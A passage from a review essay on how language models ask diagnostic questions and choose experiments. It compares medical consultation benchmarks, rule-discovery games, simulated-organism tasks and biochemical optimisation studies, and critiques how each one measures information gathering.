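The doctors also had to work without search engines, reference books or colleagues, which is unusual for them. The researchers imposed this rule because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged rushing.

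The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while most of the published figures for the models cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

SDBench is also a limited measure of testing because every patient in it has a disease that needs finding. None is healthy or has a complaint that would clear up by itself, so the benchmark can't show how often a model would diagnose a rare disease in someone who didn't have one. Being slow to suspect a rare disease such as Erdheim–Chester will lower a doctor's score on these cases, although it works very well in ordinary practice.

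Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object to pitting doctors against AI and argue that people and machines do better together than either does alone. SDBench didn't include doctors working with a model, so its results can't settle whether that claim is true.

### How much accuracy is lost when a model has to ask?

SDBench doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked the necessary information or because it misread what it had. Two benchmarks from 2026 address this by giving each model the same cases twice, once in full and once as a consultation.

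Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, introduced EviMed, which has 200 cases from each of five collections, ranging from exam questions and hospital records to reports of rare diseases. They split every case into single facts, such as one symptom or one test result. A simulated patient holds the facts about symptoms and history, and a simulated "reporter" holds the test results. The model has 16 turns, and its coverage is the share of all the facts that it uncovers.

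They tested ten models. The table gives averages over the five collections for six of them:

| Model | Correct with the full case | Correct when it had to ask | Loss in percentage points | Facts uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 24.2 | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 34.2 | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 24.3 | 56.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2% | 45.5% | 21.7 | 45.0% |
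| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 32.2% | 18.9 | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 14.2 | 50.1% |

The ten models lost about 20 points on average. The loss was greater for rare diseases, where GPT-5 fell from 75% to 37% in one collection.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, uncovered more of the facts than GPT-5 but gave the correct diagnosis less than half as often. Long and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 reasons better from limited information. GPT-5 may also have asked for facts that were more useful for the diagnosis. Coverage, the share of facts uncovered, doesn't measure this because it weights every fact equally. In a case with 35 facts, a model that ordered only a conclusive biopsy would score about 3%.

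In the two hardest collections, coverage was higher in cases that models got right than in cases they got wrong. That fits with missing information causing failures, although both the facts and the diagnosis may just be easier to find in some cases.

An experiment with pairs of models is more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions, while GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, checked whether the evidence supported it and sent back a note of what was missing. The pair diagnosed 58.2% of cases correctly, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini filled both roles using the same method. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy was 27.1%. A model that diagnoses poorly can therefore still ask useful questions, at least when a model that diagnoses better tells it what to look for.

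### Did better questions make the difference?

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Hx2Dx* that success in a consultation depends mainly on gathering information, and specifically on asking questions that distinguish between competing diagnoses.

Their benchmark uses 1,000 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published between 1992 and June 2026. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit, then has up to 50 turns to ask questions and order tests. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, plays the patient, supplies the published test results and grades the diagnosis. If the patient's doctors didn't do a test, it reports the test as unavailable rather than inventing a result.

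Ravenda and colleagues also removed the final diagnosis from the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful model, and had the other models diagnose the patients from those transcripts. The last column of the table gives the results. All the figures include partly correct answers, which name the right kind of disease but not the exact one.

| Model | Full case | Own consultation | Loss in percentage points | GLM's consultation |
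|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

If only exact diagnoses count, GLM's success rate in its own consultations falls to 36.6%, and the three weakest models are all below 8%.

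When the models were given each other's transcripts, Llama 4 Scout doubled its success rate without any change to its medical knowledge. GPT-6 Luna, the best model with the full case, did better with GLM's consultations than with its own. Success therefore depends heavily on the information gathered in the consultation, and a model that is good at diagnosis may be mediocre at asking questions.

But Ravenda and colleagues didn't score any question on how well it discriminated between diagnoses, and GLM's transcripts could have helped the weaker models for other reasons. GLM ordered markedly more tests than any other model, so it may have found the important results simply by testing more. Its transcripts also included its written readings of scans and other images, which gave the weaker models some of its interpretation along with the evidence. And a run of increasingly specific tests for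 one disease suggests that the interviewer suspects it, even after the diagnosis has been removed from the transcript.

The other argument for the claim relies on counts of turns and tests. Most models used slightly more of both in the cases they got wrong than in those they got right. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all their 50 turns, yet their success rates differed by more than 20 points. From this, Ravenda and colleagues infer that how well the requests discriminate between diagnoses matters, not how many there are. The counts do show that using many turns isn't enough for success, but they don't reveal what made the successful consultations better. Hard cases would also lead to both more tests and more mistakes.

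Even with GLM's transcripts, the models scored 10 to 28 points lower than they did with the full case. Poor questioning probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because a full case includes the biopsy or genetic test that settled the diagnosis, and a model that reads the result doesn't have to suspect the disease first.

One could check the claim directly by calculating the EIG of each request from the differential at that turn. This would require no new consultations because the benchmark already keeps the transcripts.

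### Does the order of inquiry matter?

*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' requests with the course of the investigation described in published case reports. The researchers built the benchmark from 510 reports in eight specialties and tested four models on 225 of them. The model has 15 turns, and each successful request returns one documented finding.

In DiagTrace, unusually, the model is given the correct diagnosis at the start and has to recover the findings that led to it. Wang and colleagues chose this design to separate gathering information from making a diagnosis, so there is no loss of diagnostic accuracy to report. The model also has no competing hypotheses to separate, so no request can have any expected information gain about which disease the patient has. DiagTrace tests whether a model knows what evidence normally goes with a diagnosis, which is a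 useful but incomplete part of the skill.

| Model | Findings recovered | Pairs of requests in the documented order | Repeated categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.7% | 64.6% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 65.4% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.1% | 60.1% | 20.2% |

For the order score, a program sorts requests into ten categories, such as history, imaging and laboratory tests. For each pair of categories that appears in both the report and the consultation, it checks whether the two came in the same order. Important categories carry more weight. Random ordering would score about 50%, so the models' ordering matched the reports' only moderately.

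The last column is Wang and colleagues' measure of redundancy, which penalizes repeated categories even when the questions aren't redundant. For example, a model that orders a blood count, then a scan, then a kidney test scores worse for returning to laboratory tests, even though the kidney test is meant to provide new information.

Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed checklist on 16 cases. Its requests started with history and examination and were the same for every patient, whatever the diagnosis or the replies. Over the same number of turns, GPT-4.1 mini recovered only 2.2 percentage points more of the findings than the checklist, while Kimi K2.5 recovered 20.7 points more and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.9. Both of these larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance, even in so small a sample.

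The documented order is an uncertain standard. Two people checked the complete sequence of findings for two cases, and both found that it differed from the article's order each time. An article may also report events out of chronological order.

### Simulated patients and published cases

Simulated patients mostly answer exactly what the model asks, from a tidy record, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention unrelated symptoms. The simulated patient's behaviour can also change a model's score even when the model's skill stays the same. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when GPT-4 also played the patient, but 46% when Mixtral, an older model, did, possibly because Mixtral gave less detailed answers. Long and colleagues warn that their results compare models within a simulation and don't measure readiness for clinical work.

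If the test cases have been published, a model may also have read the answers in training, which could distort the comparisons in either direction. When a model recognises a case only from the full write-up, having to ask questions will appear to reduce its accuracy more than it really does. A model that recognises the case from the opening sentence can request the conclusive test immediately and appear better at choosing questions than it is.

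Nori and colleagues guarded against this by holding back their 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The panel did about as well on these as on the older ones, so memory is unlikely to explain its success. Ravenda and colleagues suggest separating their cases by date but haven't yet done so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) splits the journal's cases at each model's knowledge cutoff month and compares how often the model's differential includes the right diagnosis for cases before and after it.

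The benchmarks also differ in how they handle a model's request for something that isn't in the record. As with the reference lists for single replies, a sensible request can go unrewarded. If the model requests a scan that the patient's doctors never ordered, the request adds nothing to coverage in EviMed. In Hx2Dx, the model is told that the scan is unavailable, the kind of answer that Nori and colleagues stopped using because it gave players a clue. DiagTrace may count the scan as an unnecessary request, which its main alignment score penalises twice as heavily as a missed one.

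Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis and that experts may disagree about which facts are necessary. SDBench avoids this problem by accepting any route that ends in the right diagnosis, but this requires a model with access to the diagnosis to make up some of the evidence.

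## Do models choose experiments that separate rival causes?

A patient's record contains only the results that somebody obtained, so a model can make a good request and get no result. Artificial systems avoid this problem because the model can run any experiment, and the researchers who built the system can work out what every other experiment would have shown.

Psychologists have studied how people choose such experiments since 1960, when Peter Wason gave 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers fitted a hidden rule. They had to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

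Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. Both the guess and the true rule predict "yes", so the test can't separate them. Trying 1, 2, 3 would, because the guess predicts "no" and the true rule predicts "yes".

Wason compared how many tests contradicted a person's current guess (incompatible tests) with how many agreed with it (compatible tests). *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six people who got the rule right at their first announcement averaged 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, while those who got it wrong averaged 0.24. Of the 29 people, 21 eventually found the rule.

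### A test that fits the guess can still refute it

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that people who test cases they expect to fit aren't necessarily biased, because such a test can also prove a guess wrong, depending on whether the hidden rule is broader or narrower than the guess.

If we swap the guess and the rule in the last example, the person guesses "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two". Trying 1, 2, 3 is now a compatible test, and the answer "no" refutes the guess. An incompatible test such as 6, 4, 2 would get a "no" under both rules, so it wouldn't help the person tell which is right.

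Counting incompatible tests is therefore only a rough way to measure how many tests separate rival hypotheses. It works best when the hidden rule is broad, as Wason's was.

### Eleven models play the number game

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play 80 games with 16 hidden rules. Each game opened with three numbers that fitted four of the rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all primes", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". In each of 45 rounds, the model gave its current guess at the rule, tested three numbers, and received a "yes" or "no" for whether they fitted the rule. It was never told whether a guess was correct.

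To classify the tests, a second model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next three numbers fitted that guess. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the classifications and agreed with 197.

The researchers count eleven models, but three of these are Qwen3 models that they ran a second time with reasoning switched on. The table gives results for seven of the eleven. The ratio is the number of incompatible tests per compatible test, and the last four columns refer to two special prompts, described after the table.

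| Model | Rules found | Ratio | Rules found, "opposites" prompt | Ratio | Rules found, "two rules" prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 | 14% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 | 40% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 | 60% | 0.77 |
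| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 | 78% | 0.77 |

With the ordinary prompt, all eleven models made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Only about one in eight of Qwen3-32B's tests with reasoning was incompatible. GPT-4o found 11% of the rules, all on its first guess, so its 45 rounds of testing never led it to a new correct rule.

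Models and prompts with higher ratios generally found more rules. But turning on reasoning helped all three Qwen3 models find more rules while sharply lowering their ratios, so the ratio alone can't explain how many rules a model finds.

Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad, but some are narrow, such as "all end with 1" and "all cube numbers". A model that guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end with 1" can refute its guess by trying 3, 5, 7, which counts as a compatible test because it fits the guess. A more direct measure would be how often the answer to a test would differ among the four rules that fit the opening numbers.

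### What the remedies changed

Both special prompts come from research on people. The "opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. If the example's numbers are all negative, the model might try positive ones. The "two rules" prompt asks for one rule that describes the sets that fit (called DAX) and another for those that don't (called MED).

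For the six models that reasoned, the prompts raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56%. For the five that did not reason, the "opposites" prompt raised the share by about six percentage points and the "two rules" prompt lowered it by about six. Neither prompt clearly changed how often those five made incompatible tests.

The effect also depended on the rule. Qwen3-14B with reasoning found 7% of the rules about positive and negative numbers with the ordinary prompt, 13% with "opposites" and 73% with "two rules". Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, went from finding 87% of the rules about odd and even numbers to 53% when it had to look for two rules.

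The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to imitate tests chosen under the "opposites" prompt, and gave the trained models only the ordinary prompt. On rules that hadn't appeared in training, Qwen3-32B improved from 41% to 64%. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on the larger model's tests, improved from 21% to 59%.

Some of this carried over to a different puzzle, in which a machine switches on when the right objects are on it. Qwen3-32B solved 57% of these puzzles before training and 77% after. The untrained model solved 86% with the "opposites" prompt. The gains for Qwen3-8B were small enough to be due to chance.

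Trained models also got several more attempts at competition mathematics problems they had answered wrongly. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of one set, compared with 33% without the training, while Qwen3-32B showed no clear gain. These results are weaker evidence about choosing tests, because a model can correct a solution without testing one explanation against another.

### Adults and models with the same machine

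In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar machine to 102 adults and six models. Some of the four objects were "nexioms". Any one nexiom switched the machine on under an OR rule, while under an AND rule all the nexioms had to be on it together. Participants could test any combination of objects and stop whenever they liked, then had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

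The table shows how often they got both completely right. Each rule had 51 adults, and each model had 24 attempts at it.

| Who explored | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models did worse than the best human explorers under the AND rule. No model could have beaten that group, because by definition it included only people who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the best explorers.

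The researchers measured progress by counting how many of the 32 combinations of nexioms and rule still fitted the results. Both people and models made slower progress under the AND rule, but their starting points may explain this more than the rule itself does.

Suppose two of four objects are nexioms, and someone tests each object alone. Under an OR rule, each nexiom switches the machine on, so four tests solve the puzzle. Under an AND rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, which leaves eleven possible sets of two or more nexioms. If the person instead removes one object at a time from the full set, four tests identify the nexioms under an AND rule, because the machine goes off whenever one is missing. Under an OR rule, it stays on every time.

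The average adult began with single objects and gradually moved to pairs. A player who switched to sets of three after four failures would need at most eight tests. To choose well here, a player has to notice that a kind of test that works for one hypothesis is nearly useless for another.

Another group of adults planned their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the AND rule, 12% of them identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of people who only watched another person's tests and 69% of those who ran their own.

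### A simulated organism with one fault

Working out what a hypothesis predicts is easy with numbers or a simple machine. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a system where this is much harder.

Their test environment, LUCA, simulates organisms with three external signals, three measurable traits and 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity. Each organism has one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal stuck on. The genes have invented names, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help.

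The model can't see how the genes are connected. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or switches on signals, and then reads the three traits. It must name the fault before it can try a remedy, so a successful remedy can't influence the diagnosis.

Models were better at curing organisms than at explaining what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 but correctly diagnosed 35%. A change to another gene can cancel out the effects of the fault, so a model can cure an organism without identifying the fault.

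### Simulating every fault

Because Gogleva and colleagues knew how each organism worked, they could identify its discriminating experiments in three steps:

1. They simulated every possible fault and kept as rivals those that would produce nearly the same three traits as the real one, to within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They simulated all 63 available interventions, first with the real fault and then with each rival.
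3. They counted an intervention as discriminating if at least one trait would differ by more than 0.10 between the real fault and a rival.

Of the 60 organisms, 14 had no rival faults. In another 39, experiments could separate the real fault from every rival, and in 24 of those a single experiment was enough. The other seven had at least one rival that no available experiment could rule out.

The researchers then looked at the 43 organisms with at least one rival cause that an experiment could rule out. The models ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before giving a diagnosis, and 24.1% of the experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% expected from choosing at random. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it amounts to only about one extra discriminating experiment in every twenty.

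This comparison is a little harsh, because the models didn't have the researchers' list of rival faults. A model might run an excellent test between two faults it was considering that weren't on the list. The models also had to learn how the genes were connected, and an experiment that helps with this can be useful in combination with another, even if it gives the same result under every rival fault.

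### Why the evidence didn't lead to the diagnosis

Models ran at least one discriminating experiment in 91% of sessions on these organisms, but their diagnoses in those sessions were right only 30% of the time. They usually had plenty of time to use the result, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating one. A given model did no better in the sessions where it ran more experiments.

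In one session, a model suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the real fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted, but not by enough to count as discriminating. The model blamed G008, and then cured the organism despite the wrong diagnosis. After committing to that diagnosis, the model ran an experiment that clearly contradicted it, in which one trait came out at 0.60 when a fault in G008 predicted 0.79.

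To find out where the reasoning failed, the researchers tested models on parts of the problem separately. They first gave models two possible faults, the result each predicted for one experiment, and the actual result. On 69 results that distinguished between the faults, every model picked the right fault at least 97% of the time. Most were also very good at deciding whether to keep or abandon a given hypothesis.

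Models were much worse at recognising when a result could not distinguish between the two predictions. In 43 cases where the predictions were almost identical, models correctly called the result undetermined only 30–53% of the time. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer, even though the prompt included a warning that small differences were common.

The next probes used complete records of experiments from 43 sessions, 42 of them by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each model identified the fault from these records. The last column gives its results from its own experiments on the same organisms.

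| Model | Two faults, with predictions | Two faults, no predictions | No faults suggested | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

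When models were given the predictions, they could find the decisive result even in a long record. Their accuracy fell steeply when they had to work out the predictions themselves, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5 did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The researchers found the same drop when they repeated both probes with records from Qwen 3.5.

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out what each cause predicts. The results fit this conclusion, but the probe may cause some of the difficulty. Models had to answer within 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which left little room to reason about how 20 genes interact. It is also odd that Qwen 3.5 named the exact fault in 77% of cases without any suggestions but chose correctly between two suggested faults in only 53%.

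It is also unclear how well a perfect reasoner would have done. The researchers calculated the predictions from the organism's full wiring, whereas a model had to infer that wiring from about two dozen experiments. The records may not always have contained enough information to infer it, although Qwen 3.5's 77% suggests that they often did.

The last two columns show that the choice of experiments mattered too. GPT-4o, which ran only 7.4 experiments per session on average, was right four times as often with the borrowed records as with its own. In the study of the machine, people did worse with another person's tests, but those tests came from a randomly matched participant, while most models here were given the tests of a better investigator.

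### Testing a cause in both directions

Models rarely gave the right diagnosis unless they had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component. They were right in 71% of sessions where they did both, 4% where they changed the activity in only one direction, and none where they never changed it. This pattern held for all seven models.

Gogleva and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that testing in both directions causes success. Comparing the two directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, but a model that already favors the right gene may also be more likely to test it thoroughly.

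Such tests may not be enough. One of their comparison programs systematically blocked and boosted every gene, and had the general formula for how genes affect one another. It predicted the results of new experiments with 93% accuracy, but its diagnosis score was only 10%, close to the 7.5% for random guessing. The results of blocking and boosting a gene evidently don't help unless one can work out what they imply about the fault.

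### Stated hypotheses and chosen samples

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared five models' stated plans for what to test with what they then chose. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 worked on seven published datasets, including data on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts.

The goal was to find the best sample, such as the reaction with the highest yield. A sample is a combination of choices, for example of solvent, base, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst). In each of ten rounds, the model proposed three to ten samples and then saw their measured results.

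GPT-5-mini extracted about seven hypotheses per round from the models' written reasoning. Around 45% described an option as good, 40% described an untried or uncertain option as worth exploring, and 15% described an option as best avoided. The models' choices mostly matched these hypotheses. They selected roughly 80–90% of the options described as good, 70–85% of those described as worth exploring and 10–20% of those described as best avoided.

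Even so, the samples the models chose were not very exploratory. They were closer to samples already tested than those chosen by a statistical program that picked whatever it expected to score best. How strongly the models said they intended to explore had no measurable connection with how unusual their samples were, and only a weak one with how many new options the samples included.

These findings are compatible because a model can try a new ligand while copying everything else from an earlier sample. The experiment follows from the model's hypothesis but may provide little information about other possible combinations.

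Sometimes a model didn't act on its hypothesis. In one set of reactions, the best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh. When GPT-5.4 mentioned this ligand, it often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target", but it included the ligand in only 5.6% of its samples, compared with 63.3% for the much better-known X-Phos. When the researchers replaced the chemical names and descriptions with unrelated words, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand 48.5% of the time.

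Telling models to explore made no difference. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each sample helped somewhat, and models explored more when they had the tool but could no longer see the list of past results. Akke and colleagues take this as evidence that the list keeps models close to what they have already tried. But more exploration didn't reliably lead to better samples.

The study is less directly about rival causes than the others are. A model looking for a high yield may reasonably choose a promising sample over an informative one. The analysis also covers only hypotheses about single options, so it misses hypotheses such as "this ligand works well, but only at high temperature".

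### Where task design may explain the differences

GPT-5's success with the machine and GPT-5.1's poor results with the simulated organisms needn't mean that GPT-5 is a much better experimenter. The machine has 32 possible explanations, and each gives an exact prediction for every test. In LUCA, a model has to discover the wiring before it can predict much.

Difficult predictions can't explain how models choose tests in the number game, because checking whether 1, 2, 3 fits a guess is trivial. The game has endless possible rules, and the model has to generate them itself. It must also state one guess before each test, which may lead it to test only that guess. The adults and models exploring the nexiom machine didn't have to commit to an answer until they had finished.

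Jhaveri and colleagues found that models mostly chose tests that agreed with their current guess, whereas Akke and colleagues found that models changed their beliefs too much in response to new results. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns which test a model chooses and the second how it reacts to the result. In the LUCA probes, models also sometimes overreacted, abandoning a hypothesis after an uninformative result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

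## Why do models ask redundant or uninformative questions?

The experiments with simulated organisms suggested that models may propose poor tests because they often can't work out what each hypothesis predicts. A model may also lack the knowledge it needs, lose track of earlier answers, or settle on one hypothesis too early. Its training may have rewarded answers more than questions. A good question may also seem uninformative because the simulated answerer failed to match it to the right fact.

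The evidence is strongest that models ask redundant questions because they lose track of earlier answers, and uninformative ones because they fail to foresee the results. Mismatches with the simulated answerer certainly happen, but it isn't clear how many of the seemingly wasted questions they explain. The next best-supported cause is missing knowledge, which must cause some failures but can't explain several of the clearest ones. The evidence that models commit too early is weaker, and the idea that training causes the problem is conjecture.

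### Choosing facts before and after seeing the results

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared the facts a model obtains by asking with the facts it picks out once it has read the whole case. The study divided 320 medical cases into single facts, such as one symptom or one test result. The main model was DeepSeek V3.2, according to the paper's appendices, although the main text names GPT-5.5. It worked under three conditions:

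- Fullsight: the model reads the complete case and gives a diagnosis.
- Foresight: the model starts with the patient's opening complaint and makes one request at a time. Each request can bring at most one new fact.
- Hindsight: the model reads all the facts, but not the diagnosis, and ranks the six most useful ones. A fresh copy of the model then diagnoses the patient from the opening complaint and the top-ranked facts alone.

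The main comparison uses 181 of the 190 cases that the model diagnosed correctly from the complete case.

| Requests made or facts chosen | Correct with foresight | Correct with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |

In 140 of these cases, Ling let the model continue to twelve requests, and it then diagnosed 47.9% of the cases correctly. With a single fact chosen in hindsight instead, it diagnosed 57.1% correctly.

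One patient was a 22-year-old man who had torn a tendon in his ring finger and complained of pain and swelling. In hindsight, the model put first that his finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he couldn't bend the joint nearest the tip. Those two facts were enough for the right diagnosis. With foresight, the model made six requests, got four other facts, including his blood pressure, and diagnosed an infected joint.

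Nobody could match the hindsight results by asking questions, because the model chose those facts after reading them. Another patient had been coughing for two months and turned out to have Valley fever, a fungal infection. The model's top-ranked fact was that a tissue sample contained the fungus. A doctor who knows only about the cough wouldn't normally start with a biopsy, and couldn't know that it would be conclusive. The second-ranked fact was that the man had been hiking near Phoenix, which a routine question about travel might have revealed. Adding either fact to what the model had learned by asking questions led it to the right diagnosis.

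The gap between foresight and hindsight therefore comes partly from questions the model should have asked and partly from results that nobody could have foreseen. The model may also have guessed the diagnosis from the complete set of facts and then picked the ones that supported it. Human reviewers judged that the chosen facts gave the answer away in only 1% of the 100 cases they reviewed, but a fact can be hard to foresee even if it doesn't name the disease. Ling didn't measure how well an expert could do with the same starting information, so we can't tell how much of the gap is avoidable.

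The gap also varies between models. Ling gave 59 cases to four models. After three requests, the gap was 20.3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 23.7 for GLM 5.2 and 18.6 for GPT-5.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8.5 points, which could be due to chance.

### Good requests that get the wrong reply

In the 181 main cases, the model made 1,086 requests. Of these, 58.7% returned a new fact, 25.3% returned a fact the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. Three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. The first request returned something new 90.6% of the time, and the sixth did so 41.4% of the time.

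The simulated answerer was a simple program that compared the words in a request with the words in each fact. It favoured facts of the requested type, such as laboratory results, and returned the closest match. A model could therefore ask something new and get an old fact back because the wording was similar, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the questions were redundant.

This happened to the man with the torn tendon. In its third request, the model asked about the finger's appearance and range of motion. The case recorded that he couldn't bend the joint, but the program returned the finding of tenderness that the model already had. In its fourth, the model asked for a blood count and received his blood pressure, which the study counted as a new fact. In its sixth, it asked about fever and any history of injury, and the program found no match, although the case described the caught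 jersey.

The model had asked about both of the facts it needed. Ling acknowledges that the program can return mismatched facts, but uses this case to illustrate the difference between recognising evidence and obtaining it. The score makes the model's choice of questions look much worse than it was. We can't tell from one example how often this happened, but the foresight results may understate how well the model asked questions.

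To test whether wording was the problem, Ling replaced free requests with a fixed menu of 103 targets, such as an examination of the skin. The model saw the names of the targets but not their results. On 120 of the cases, it diagnosed 31.7% correctly after three requests, both with the menu and with free requests, compared with 75.0% in hindsight. Ling concludes that mismatched wording and requests for missing information can't be the only reasons for the gap.

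The menu is a weaker test of this than it appears, because each choice still went through the word-matching program. About 17% of menu choices matched nothing, almost the same share as for free requests. In one lupus case, the model chose the skin examination three times in a row and got nothing, though the record described a butterfly-shaped rash on the patient's cheeks. It received that finding only when it chose the history of the skin complaint.

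The menu also led to more repeats. Over six requests, 47% of menu choices returned a known fact, compared with 26% of free requests. The published prompts suggest a reason. When the model wrote its own requests, the prompt listed every earlier request and its result, but the menu prompt listed only the facts obtained so far. After a wasted menu choice, the model therefore had the same information as before, with no sign that it had already tried that target.

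The menu did help in another comparison, of four models on 50 cases. After three requests, each model was 2 to 12 points more accurate with the menu than with free requests, but still 8 to 18 points less accurate than in hindsight.

A further experiment with 200 cases from EviMed gives better evidence that the choice of facts matters. In EviMed, a benchmark of simulated consultations by Long and colleagues, language models play the patient and report the test results, so the answers don't depend on simple word matching. Ling found that after three turns of questioning, DeepSeek V3.2 had 2.98 facts on average and was right in 16.0% of cases. With three facts chosen in hindsight, it was right in 36.0%. Neither the number of facts nor a faulty matching program can explain the 20-point difference.

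### Too few facts, or the wrong ones?

With the word-matching program, the model also ended up with fewer facts than it had made requests. Ling corrected for this by limiting hindsight in each case to the number of facts the requests had produced. If three requests had produced only two facts, the model diagnosed the patient from the top two facts in its hindsight ranking.

Hindsight accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.0%, still far above the 33.1% the model reached by asking. The gap shrank from 40.3 to 29.8 points, so having fewer facts explains about a quarter of it. Most of the gap comes from which facts the model had. In 64.6% of cases, the model's six requests never produced the fact it ranked first in hindsight.

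This correction equalises the number of facts but doesn't fix the program's mistakes, since a blood pressure reading returned instead of a blood count still counts as one fact. So some of the remaining 29.8 points may also come from bad matches.

Ling then tested whether the missing facts mattered. Of 114 diagnoses that were still wrong after three requests, adding the missing top-ranked fact corrected 19, while adding a different unseen fact from the same case corrected six. In a later experiment on 33 cases, the top-ranked fact corrected 39% to 48% of wrong diagnoses, depending on when it was added, and the other fact corrected 3% to 9%.

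The two experiments gave different estimates of the size of the effect, but in both, a missing fact clearly caused some of the wrong diagnoses. The model also usually stayed wrong in both experiments even after receiving the fact it had ranked as most useful, so better questions alone wouldn't have solved those cases.

### Losing track of earlier answers

Choudhury and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4o generation often fail to account for what earlier answers ruled out, and that this gets worse as the conversation gets longer.

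In one game of Twenty Questions, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the hidden person was male and was often associated with civil rights or social justice. When asked for people who fit this description, it proposed 15 names, including two women, Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

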